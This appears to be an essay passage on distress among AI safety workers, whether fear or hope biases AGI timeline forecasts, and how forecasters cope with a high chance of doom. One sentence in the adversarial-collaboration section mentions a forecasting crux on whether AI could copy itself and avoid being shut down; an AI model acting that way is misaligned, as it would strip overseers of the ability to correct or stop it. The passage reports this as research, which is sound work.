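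Greenberg's respondents look worse in four of the six rows, but in three of those four the academics had to meet a stricter standard. Choosing "anxiety or worry" from a list is much easier than reaching a clinical threshold on a questionnaire. The comparison also includes a rate of 39% for symptoms of an anxiety disorder among postdocs, so the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. In the last row, the academics have the higher figure even though their question was narrower. If "very few" of Greenberg's respondents had a clinical disorder, they may be in better health than doctoral students, about a quarter of whom have significant symptoms of depression, but he gave no exact number. Overall, the table gives little reason to think that people working on these problems are unusually distressed for their age and type of work.

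A second commenter objected that academia makes people miserable through bad pay, a surplus of PhDs and a lack of job security. The commenter argued that AI safety has more money but similar or worse rates of distress, which suggests that something else is hurting people.

Zsolt Kelly Bene answered that money in a field doesn't mean secure jobs. A 2025 estimate found about 1,100 full-time positions at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, which probably misses a few thousand people. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, plus about 300 of other kinds. Many last nine weeks to five months, so they can't be compared directly with full-time jobs, but temporary work is clearly a large part of the field. About a fifth of 647 former fellows from nine programmes had done more than one fellowship.

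Competition for places is also severe. MATS, a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. It followed up 18 people five months after they finished an extended stay. Six were doing independent research, four were working towards a PhD, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. The sample is tiny, and some fellowships pay quite well, as the reply concedes. But postdocs usually have funding for a year or more at a time, so newcomers to AI safety are less secure by that measure.

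I think this is enough to reject the claim that AI safety lacks academia's stresses, at least for people starting out. It is much weaker evidence about permanent staff at a rich organisation. If they were as distressed as the fellows, short contracts couldn't explain their distress, but none of these figures separates the two groups.

Even after accounting for working conditions, both sides have difficulty showing how much distress the forecast causes. If conditions and rates of distress were the same in AI safety and academia, the forecast might still do harm that something else offsets, such as a sense of purpose or a close circle of colleagues. Kelly Bene cautiously concluded that similar rates are poor evidence that existential risk contributes a lot to distress, but don't show that it contributes little.

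Long hours and high stakes partly overlap as explanations for distress. Another participant in the discussion argued that people change careers and work hard because they think the stakes are enormous, and that the same belief makes them anxious. If a researcher works until midnight because they think AGI may arrive in 2027, the forecast contributes to burnout by causing overwork. But doctoral students overwork without any such belief, so a researcher who expected AGI later might still work long hours.

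High stakes can also weigh on people whatever their timeline, as Jessica Taylor's case suggested. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so they almost never think "I did enough today". Someone trying to end factory farming could say the same.

One larger survey comes closer to testing whether thinking about extinction causes distress. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a post by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, discusses the 2022 survey of effective altruists. Most respondents said their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. The answers didn't differ significantly between people focused on present problems, such as poverty, and people focused on the long-term future, who tend to think much more about extinction. If thinking about extinction seriously harmed people's mental health,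 one would expect a difference. But people who focus on the long-term future don't necessarily expect transformative AI soon, and the survey came before many people's timelines shortened in 2023. It also missed people who had left the community because being in it was bad for them.

### Who answers a survey about distress

Clearer Thinking told potential respondents that its survey was about psychological challenges, and people who had some were probably more likely to take part. This could greatly inflate the survey's estimate of how common distress is. For example, if 30% of a field of 1,000 people were struggling, and 12% of them responded but only 4% of the others did, the survey would get 36 responses from people who were struggling and 28 from people who weren't. That would mean 56% of respondents were struggling, nearly twice the true figure for the field.

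An earlier survey of effective altruists suggests how strong selection effects can be. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* covers 303 people, 71% of whom had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder or suspected they had one. It concluded that selection was certainly at work, but couldn't tell whether people with mental disorders were drawn to effective altruism or to the survey.

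Some biases may instead lead to undercounting distress, since exhausted people might not want to fill in another form. Clearer Thinking also included people who had left the field, which avoids counting only those who coped. But including them may raise the reported rates, since some presumably left because of the strain.

Greenberg's survey had no control group either. The academic figures are a makeshift substitute for one, since they come from different years, countries and questionnaires. The Centre for Effective Altruism's team did not know of anyone who had compared effective altruists with otherwise similar people outside the community.

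No published study seems to have compared people's distress with the length of their timelines, which is the most important gap in the evidence on whether the forecast causes distress. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study that comes fairly close. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 Americans about their p(doom) and looked for links with their psychological characteristics. But a p(doom) doesn't specify a date, and few members of the public have a considered timeline.

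### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would use a random sample drawn from lists of employees and fellows at AI safety organisations, and pay them to take part so that contented people also have a reason to answer. The researchers would ask the same questions of doctoral students in machine learning, who have the same insecurity and competition. They would also ask people who work on animal welfare, who feel that enormous suffering depends on their efforts too, but don't expect the problem they work on to kill them.

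Everyone would fill in the standard depression and anxiety questionnaires that Hajek and colleagues used, so the results could be compared with those of several thousand Germans. They would also give their probability of AGI by several fixed dates, using the same definition of AGI, along with their p(doom), contract length, working hours and any history of mental illness.

The most useful comparison would be between people with similar jobs but different timelines. For example, researchers could compare two groups of fellows on three-month contracts, one with a median forecast of 2029 and the other with a median of 2045. If the first group is more anxious, short contracts can't be the reason. Comparing fellows with permanent staff who have the same timeline would show how much job insecurity adds to their anxiety. Researchers should also record working hours but be careful about adjusting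 for them, because if the forecast makes people overwork, the adjustment would remove part of the forecast's effect.

Such a study needn't be very large. Hajek and colleagues calculated that 85 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Greenberg's survey was about the right size to find a fairly strong link between timelines and distress, if it had asked when respondents expected transformative AI. Detecting a weak correlation of 0.1 would take nearly 800 people, which would be hard to recruit from such a small field. Rethink Wellbeing, a group that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, launched a community survey in 2026, and adding a question about timelines to the next one would take almost no effort.

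A correlation wouldn't show whether the forecast or the distress came first, because anxious people may be quicker to believe that disaster is near. Researchers could investigate this by questioning the same people every month and waiting for their forecasts to change. November 2026 would have been a good opportunity, because METR's estimate shortened some timelines within weeks while contracts presumably stayed the same. If distress rose most among the people whose forecasts changed most, that would be fairly good evidence that forecasts cause distress, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because alarming news can frighten people directly as well as change their forecasts.

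Admissions to programmes like MATS could isolate the effect of the job. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, and their timelines should be similar on average at the time of the decision. Researchers could follow both groups for a year. If the people who narrowly missed a place became more distressed than those who narrowly got one, the cause would have to be something that happened after the decision, such as disappointment or a lack of income, rather than the forecasts they already held.

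## Whether emotion biases the forecasts

If anxious people are quicker to believe that disaster is near, anxiety may partly cause some of the forecasts that seem to produce it. Hope could also bias the predicted date, if people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. People who build AI may find reasons to think the danger is distant or small because they would rather not face it.

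### Hoping to live long enough

The *Maes-Garreau law* holds that people who look forward to a radical technology tend to predict that it will arrive just before they are likely to die. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn 70. Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the dates matched every time. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data, and Kelly's own small search found only that many people expect such things within their lifetime.

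The table shows what the law implies for two people in late 2026 who both expect to live to 80. It also includes a rival theory, that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. A date in that range is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but far enough off that nobody is likely to prove them wrong during their career.

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected year of death | 2076 | 2046 |
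| Predicted date under the Maes-Garreau law | Early 2070s | Early 2040s |
| Predicted date if AI is always 15 to 25 years away | 2041–2051 | 2041–2051 |

The 60-year-old gives roughly the same date under either theory, so it takes young predictors to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested both theories on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. In 55 cases they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death, before or after. If the gaps had ranged evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about 10 would have fallen in that window by chance. The test also favored the law by counting predictions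 that AI would arrive shortly after the predictor's death, when it would be too late to save them.

AI Impacts used a later version of the same data to compare predictors' ages with the number of years they expected to wait. If the law held, older people would expect a much shorter wait, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

The data fit the rival theory better. Of the 95 dates, 34 were between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how people reached their predictions as one about who was an expert. The mistake doesn't affect the test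 of the Maes-Garreau law, because that test relied on lifespans.

When Armstrong regrouped the predictions correctly, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and it's unclear why they differ. AGI researchers may expect AGI fairly soon because they have devoted their careers to it, or they may have chosen those careers because they already expected it.

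None of this rules out wishful thinking in general. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone's life, so the law might still hold for mind uploading. Someone who expects AI to kill them would have reason to hope it arrives after their natural death, a case the law doesn't cover. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

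### Fear, praise and consistency

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, thinks people sound alarmed about AI partly because alarm is rewarded. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, he describes people who began with mild warnings, received some attention or praise, and became more alarmist. They then felt obliged to stay consistent with what they had said publicly. He also suspects commercial motives. Large AI companies may want regulations that burden their competitors, and investors may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.

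Ng doesn't say how many people this describes, and he admits that any one person's motives are hard to guess. The pressure to be consistent also applies to people who have publicly dismissed the danger as science fiction, as Ng has. Many experts' timelines lengthened in 2025, but such changes should be rare if that pressure were the main influence on worried forecasters. In mid-2025, one of the people behind *AI 2027* wrote that his median had moved about a year later, to the end of 2028, and that this was "really nice, psychologically". He revised his date despite having a public position to defend, though he also privately wished for more time.

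Tadepalli's complaint that recent revisions look suspiciously asymmetric is harder to dismiss. But most of the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were reacting to the same estimate from METR, so twenty such revisions are closer to one independent revision than to twenty.

People worried about AI may also be tempted to underestimate the danger. One forum commenter admitted that group loyalty and the desire to be proved right give such people, the commenter included, emotional reasons to believe in doom. But most of them are also technology enthusiasts, the commenter wrote, and feel a strong urge to overrate arguments that AI is safe so that they can finally say "let's build it!"

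In late 2022 a LessWrong writer who had been involved in CFAR's workshops made a more personal argument, that dread about AI often includes an older pain unrelated to AI. The writer argued that a racing heart prepares the body to fight or run away, which helps only if the danger is minutes away. Nobody can stop AI within minutes, so a person whose body reacts this way must be responding to something else. The writer thought it was usually a feeling the person couldn't bear, and that thinking hard about AI distracted them from it, much as drinking distracts an alcoholic. The distraction brings relief without removing the cause, so they need more of it. When such people meet, they confirm one another's alarm.

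He was describing himself in 2015 and 2016, a period that ended in a brush with severe depression. In a second essay, in 2025, he guessed that the pain might have begun in infancy, before a child has words for it, and compared the group to babies who cry louder because nobody picks them up. He stressed that the arguments about AI might still be correct.

Some readers recognised themselves in the description. Others said it didn't fit them at all, including one who still thought AGI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another reader considered themselves more traumatised than most people in the community, yet had much longer timelines.

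One reader imagined being locked in a room with a five-digit combination lock on the door and a few days before dying of thirst. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours. Waiting another minute would make no difference, but you would have good reason to start soon. Someone replied that a pounding heart won't help you turn the dials. That seems right, and the writer's point about panic seems reasonable, but people can be in a great hurry without being deluded.

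Another reader objected that the same argument could be made against anything people care about, because any disagreement can be called a symptom. The writer had indeed told readers that their need to hear about "the real AI problem" came from their addiction. An argument can't be tested by asking the people it describes if all their objections count in its favour.

People who have stopped being afraid are more informative, because we would expect a belief that depended on fear to weaken once the fear was gone. One reader wrote that the essay closely matched how they used to operate and would have been tremendously good advice back then, but that they still thought AI might kill everyone. A forum user worried that it was all "just a form of group mental illness" among people who shared a passion for groundless prediction and a distrust of the powerful that came from sad childhoods. Yet the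 calmer and more grounded this user felt, the healthier it seemed to acknowledge the risk. These are only two self-reports, and people can keep a belief out of habit or loyalty long after the fear has passed.

A community can also give a misleading impression of its forecasts even if nobody in it is biased. In 2025, the essayist believed that worried people mostly expected AGI within a few years. Somebody better connected told him that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The most alarming forecasts had attractive websites and a YouTube video, which most of the others lacked. A newcomer who averages what they hear will get a date that is too early.

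### Denial

Bengio blames motivated cognition for his own slowness to worry about AI safety, and he suspects that his colleagues also prefer arguments that let them keep thinking well of their work. This would help explain how rational people who share his values can disagree with him so strongly. He adds in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that uncertainty makes motivated cognition easier, because developers who can't tell how hard it will be to make AI safe can easily convince themselves that they will manage it.

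*5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes a fictional manager, Alan, who runs a language model project at a large technology company. He expects it to make him rich enough to buy the house his wife dreams of. When a journalist asks him about the risk of extinction, he has strong psychological reasons not to take the question seriously. The essay grants that there are also rational grounds for dismissing the risk.

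A campaigner for a pause in AI development says people often tell him they don't want to look into the subject because it sounds so bad. He also finds it suspicious that unworried people give such different arguments: some think AGI is far away, some think it will be safe by default, and some wouldn't mind if AI replaced us. But different people can be unworried for different reasons, and worried people also disagree about how disaster would happen. It would be more suspicious if the same person switched to a new argument each time the last one failed.

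Denial seems to affect how dangerous people think AI is more than when they expect it to arrive. The heads of AI companies have a lot to lose if the public turns against AI, yet they expect AGI soon. Their interests give them a reason to believe that it will go well. Many AI researchers underestimated how fast AI would progress, but so did superforecasters and the public, who had no careers in AI to protect. An ordinary forecasting error explains the researchers' late dates about as well as denial does.

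Bengio says that he is probably biased too, and that people on both sides should examine the emotions behind their certainty. He also describes a disagreement about what caution meant, which outsiders could easily have mistaken for denial on one side or panic on the other. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction and that the conservative thing was to play this down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

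### Why a motive doesn't refute a forecast

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in a typed conversation. Kurzweil, who hopes that technology will let him live indefinitely, will turn 81 that year, so his date closely fits the Maes-Garreau law. But by early 2023 Bengio thought the best systems were essentially passing the test already, which would mean that Kurzweil's date was too late, even if his hope of survival influenced it.

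A forecaster's motives matter more when people rely on the forecaster's word instead of examining the argument. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and then an expert warns you that it is close. If the expert would give this warning 90% of the time when AGI really was close and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the warning triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, and your probability rises to 43%. If you then learn that the expert enjoys the attention and would have warned you 90% of the time in either case, the warning is no longer evidence, and your probability returns to 20%. You have no reason to go below 20%, though people who expose a forecaster's motives often write as if they had shown that AGI is far away.

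Showing bias would require evidence that emotion makes forecasts less accurate. Calibration records are one source. If frightened forecasters repeatedly predicted milestones too early, and calm forecasters with the same information didn't, fear would be a likely cause. The existing records show errors in the other direction but don't measure fear. For example, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that then happened. One such miss could be bad luck, but their other recent forecasts about AI were also too low.

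Readers of the LessWrong essays suggested using a standard mood questionnaire, or heart rate data from smartwatches, to see whether people feel worse once they become convinced of the risk. They also suggested checking whether worried people who take up exercise or meditation become less convinced. But people choose whether to do these things, so a proper experiment, which nobody seems to have tried, would randomly assign some forecasters to a programme that reduces anxiety and ask all of them for their timelines before and after. If the calmer group's dates shifted later by more than the others' did, fear had been making their forecasts earlier.

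### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has run the most thorough study of why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts.

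For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried expert spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
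| By 2100, AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

At the start, the worried experts thought catastrophe was 250 times as likely as the sceptics did. By the end, the ratio was still about 170, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

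Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated cognition as one possible reason why the groups barely converged. A commenter on the study thought it more likely among the worried experts, who would be among the most important people in history if they were right, than among superforecasters, who would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters have a reputation for good judgement, and they might be reluctant to admit that their first estimate was wrong by a factor of 20.

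The study's result can be explained without emotion, though. The organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, which made agreement less likely. The groups also began from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried experts were thinking of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Another commenter pointed out that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same, so the worried experts' fondness for long theoretical arguments may come from their position rather than their temperament.

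People are also stubborn about subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups gave nearly identical forecasts for highly capable AI by 2100, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast. If hope or fear distorted any of their forecasts, it was mainly p(doom), although a question about 2100 can't distinguish someone who expects such AI by 2035 from someone who expects it by 2070. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This fits the idea of group pressure, but it is also sensible to pay attention when a well-informed colleague is persuaded.

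### When a date passes

In his second essay, the LessWrong writer proposed a test of his own theory. If the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in mid-2025, he wrote, worried people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price, which investors give in advance because they don't trust themselves to decide calmly at the time. Otherwise, he expected people to say that AGI was taking slightly longer than they had thought but was now very close, and carry on.

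Many readers liked the idea of a deadline but thought 2028 was too early. By one estimate, an uneventful 2027 would be consistent with about 80% of the predictions on record. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on computation at the present rate much beyond 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived when that growth slows, people will have reason to expect a longer wait. Others saw no point in waiting for a deadline, since people can revise their forecasts every month.

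If a date passes without AGI, how much a forecaster should change their mind depends on the probability they had given to AGI arriving by then. Scott Alexander's timeline gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034. If 2027 ends without AGI, and he has learned nothing else, he should remove those 25 points and rescale the remaining 75. His chance of AGI by 2034 falls to 25/75, or 33%, and his median moves from 2034 to about 2040. For someone with the same median who had given only a 5% chance of AGI by 2027, the chance by 2034 would fall from 50% to 47%. Neither should conclude that AGI isn't coming, or that trauma had distorted their forecast, because an honest mistake could have produced the same one.

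Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database gave dates that were too early, and most were made before enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2020, most forecasters have expected slower progress than occurred, at least in what AI can do. A consistent emotional bias towards early dates would not produce that record, although different people made the older predictions.

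AI's progress in mathematics makes late 2026 feel different from mid-2025. But several leading forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers within about a year, which is roughly what the LessWrong writer predicted they would be saying. If somebody deliberately slows development and 2027 passes quietly, these forecasters can say that the warnings worked. The writer foresaw this excuse too, and asked people to agree beforehand on how to tell a warning that worked from one that was wrong.

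## How forecasters cope, and what is known to help

*Coping* is what a person does to manage a threat or the feelings it causes. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman divided it into *problem-focused* coping, which tries to reduce the threat, and *emotion-focused* coping, which tries to make the feelings bearable. Folkman later added *meaning-focused* coping, which changes what a person hopes for, values or counts as success, but not the threat itself. She added it after studying men whose partners were dying of AIDS. The men couldn't stop the disease, and many were very distressed, but they also found good moments in the day and felt that caring for someone they loved was worth doing.

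Forecasters can cope by working on the problem, for example by taking a job in AI safety. They can also manage the emotion, by taking antidepressants or not reading about AI after dinner. Or they can find meaning, by deciding that a life spent trying is a good life however it ends. One act can serve several of these purposes. Some respondents to Spencer Greenberg's survey became less anxious when they started working on the danger, though the danger was presumably about as large as before.

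Working on a problem may not be enough to make people feel better about it, especially if their own efforts hardly affect it. For a rough comparison, in 2012 the psychologist Maria Ojala published a survey of how 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds coped with climate change. The children who coped mainly by thinking about what they could do were more active on the environment, but also felt worse in general. Those who used meaning-focused coping, such as trusting that many other people were also working on the problem, felt better and were also active. These are correlations among children, so they are little guide to what would help an AI researcher, but they do count against simply advising people to work on the problem.

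### Dying with dignity or playing to win

The best-known proposal for coping with a high p(doom) is to change the goal. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He thought humanity's survival was so unlikely that people should stop investing their emotions in it and aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The date made some readers wonder whether he meant it, but the joke seems to have been mostly limited to the title.

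Yudkowsky defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | Chance afterwards | Increase | Dignity earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 bit |
| 50% | 67% | 17 percentage points | 1 bit |

Measured in log odds, a person who thinks survival almost hopeless can therefore achieve as much as a person who thinks the chances are even. Using log odds changes how large the achievement feels, but not which of two plans is better, because the plan with the higher chance of survival also has the higher log odds.

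According to *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, someone who can't stay motivated by a nearly hopeless goal can change their psychology, which rarely works, change their beliefs to become more hopeful, or change the goal, as Yudkowsky suggests. He distrusts hope because he has seen people keep up their morale by making convenient assumptions, and they seldom stop at one. If a plan depends on three assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%.

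*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* suggests why the new goal might motivate people when the old one doesn't. Its author recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it is at least 70% likely to succeed. Hardly anyone with a high p(doom) can honestly feel that about saving the world. They might feel it about finishing a piece of research that improves the odds a little, so they don't have to deceive themselves to start.

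Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy and disliked the slogan, which he found "demotivating and depressing". People normally speak of dying with dignity when a terminally ill patient chooses to end their life, and he wanted to picture somebody still fighting. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrows an image from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An *out* is a card that would still win the game for a player who is losing. If 4 of the 40 cards left in the deck are outs and the player will draw two more, the chance of drawing at least one is

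1 − (36/40 × 35/39) ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. Trying to limit the damage would only make such a player lose more slowly. They do better to make every choice as if the card were coming, while knowing that it probably isn't.

Ladish thinks hope is useful and compatible with grim probabilities. Thinking about a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail. Losing even a few good researchers this way would be a serious setback, but the report is based on one conversation, and Ladish was unsure how large the effect was.

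His readers pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. Even a few people could do this damage, because it is much easier to do enormous harm than to solve the problem. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to different outs and getting in each other's way. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The cult's nerve gas still killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway, so the example gives little reassurance. He also admitted that he didn't know of any outs himself and was working on things an out might need.

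Rodriguez copes in a similar way, by thinking about the possible worlds in which her work could matter. She feels sad about the worlds where nothing would have helped, then lets them go. This can be sound reasoning, even though it resembles the habit Yudkowsky warns against. Suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, a 20% chance that it is safe whatever anyone does, and a 20% chance that the outcome depends on people's efforts. A plan to reduce the danger can help only in the last case, so ignoring the other 80% doesn't change which plan reduces it most. It would be a mistake to start believing that this last case is the likely one, or to assume that one's own plan will work. The method also applies only to choosing between ways of reducing the danger, because the other 80% still matters for deciding how much of her life to spend on it.

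Other people stop making the outcome part of their goal. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects advice from people worried about AI, including *a way to be okay*, by Duncan Sabien. Much like the Stoics, Sabien suggests that a person should aim to do the best they can with what they have. Extinction would still be a terrible loss, but it wouldn't mean they had failed as a person. This approach probably suits people who can tell when they have done their best. It offers much less to the respondent in Greenberg's survey who almost never feels they have done enough, since people can nearly always imagine having tried harder.

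### Refusing to go mad

Journalists had often asked Yudkowsky how he was coping with the end of the world. In December 2025 he gave three answers in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which focuses more on behaviour than on goals. He expects the answers to help almost nobody.

He writes fiction, and his first answer is that going mad as the world ends is a cliché. He wouldn't write an intelligent character that way, so he chooses not to behave that way himself. He says he has avoided predictable dramatic roles since he was about nine, when he decided not to become the bitter clever boy of fantasy novels.

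Yudkowsky also tries not to make the event about himself. Many years ago he met somebody who expected to build AGI and was soon agonising over having nearly destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near success, but it bothered Yudkowsky more that they had found a new way to be the centre of the story. As a teenager, Yudkowsky had himself tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He later worked out what he had done wrong and changed his methods, but he saw no reason to make a show of remorse when there was work to do.

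His last answer is that he simply decides to stay sane. Occasionally, when he can't get out of bed, he pictures himself getting up a few seconds from now and lets the image turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that anyone would fall apart in their situation are storing the same kind of image and may end up acting it out, so he doesn't store one. He insists that this is different from believing something false because the belief is useful.

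Some evidence suggests that expectations can produce symptoms. Patients whose doctors warn them of a drug's side effects report more of those effects, even when the pill contains no drug. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that all suffering works this way. He compares some of it to the pain of touching a hot stove, which changing one's expectations won't remove. He also makes an exception for mental illness, which may need medication. But he considers doing crazy things because the world is ending "a skill issue", meaning that a person could in principle learn not to.

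That distinction is harder to draw during a crisis. When Jessica Taylor became psychotic, ideas about the end of the world, a psychedelic drug and three nights without sleep were all involved, and she could hardly have told which kind of trouble she was in. A person who has stopped sleeping and begun to feel uniquely responsible for the fate of the world should see a doctor, whatever they have decided about their sanity. The advice seems more useful for ordinary melodrama. The man who asked Yudkowsky to write the essay said it had helped him notice that he could just choose not to be melodramatic.

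Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong writer, objected that Yudkowsky had said only what *not* to do. Sotala thought that people who "go crazy" at the end of the world might not see their own behavior as crazy, because the situation is so unlike anything they have prepared for that they no longer know what a sensible response would be. For example, a person whose sense of purpose depends on leaving a mark on the world won't know what to do if they expect the world to end. Someone replied that staying still and dying quietly is already a better plan than going crazy, and that people can replace it if they find a better one.

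This is true, but it does little to help the disoriented engineer who stopped seeing the point of flossing his teeth. He was calm enough but had no plan. Another reader argued that sanity also requires people to keep taking in new information, and that contempt can make this harder. Yudkowsky says that some of the journalists who ask how he copes are now frightened themselves. If he dismisses them by saying he dislikes drama, he may miss a chance to inform the public.

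### How much to feel, and how often

Nate Soares, who was Taylor's manager at MIRI, advises people to stop adjusting their mood to the state of the world. He imagines that everyone has a "grim-o-meter" with about seven settings, which is too few to register the situation of eight billion people. Anyone who set it by the state of the world would leave it at the maximum for years. He thinks grimness exists to help a person get through something hard and immediate, so people should be grim when the work is hard and cheerful at a picnic, even though the danger to humanity is the same both times.

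The recent history of timelines supports his view. Someone whose mood followed the experts' dates would have felt better in 2025, as the dates moved later, and then much worse in 2026, though nothing in their own home or office had changed. Ladish says he has detached his own grim-o-meter because it wasn't helping him. Others can't do this at will. One LessWrong user liked the idea but had to ask how to do it, and the most practical reply was to choose a free-time activity and start it before the brooding begins.

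The opposing view is that feelings should match reality. Scammell and DivineMango quote an old essay in which Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't flee from sadness when something terrible happens, and that "it is rational to feel". They also relay another writer's warning against mistaking the habit of ignoring "useless" emotions for a healthy way of dealing with them. On Soares's side, they cite a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, who grants that the expected future is horrible but asks what theorem requires him to be glum as a result.

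These positions differ more in tone than in substance. An emotion can be warranted without being constant. Greenberg points out that a few days after losing somebody they love, people will eat breakfast without thinking about it, then be overwhelmed in the afternoon. Gretta Duleba, a former therapist who works at MIRI, has noticed the same thing about fear. When she lets herself think that her three children's lives might be cut short, she can barely breathe, but she can't physically sustain the feeling for very long, and it recedes after it peaks. In *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for a secular winter gathering, Duleba describes grieving as something people can set out to do for a while, put aside and come back to.

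Her title comes from a nursery rhyme about ailments: if there is a remedy, try to find it, and if there is none, "never mind it." For most people, the danger from AI falls mainly in the second category. She thinks people try hard to avoid admitting this. Some become rigid and try to control what they can't, some get angry at everyone, and some become depressed. But they still control much of their own lives, and she explicitly gives them permission to work on something unrelated to AI.

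*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, whose author puts the chance that things go well at perhaps 3% or 5%, accepts two ways of changing a painful feeling: making one's beliefs truer, or changing the world. It calls comforting beliefs and deliberate distraction "illegitimate" because they make people worse at dealing with whatever is causing the pain. The author chooses to be a "Looker", someone who keeps looking at the danger. They suspect that they look too much, but consider this a small correction for a world in which people look far too little.

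The author copes by accepting their feelings but not the situation. They call the effort to get rid of a painful emotion "Struggling" and find that it only makes things worse. If they let the dread be there, they can still enjoy a meal or an hour with their daughter, and the dread often fades into the background on its own. They also warn that forecasters may raise their p(doom) for comfort, because people often prefer a definite bad outcome to an uncertain one, and someone who already expects the worst has less to fear from the news.

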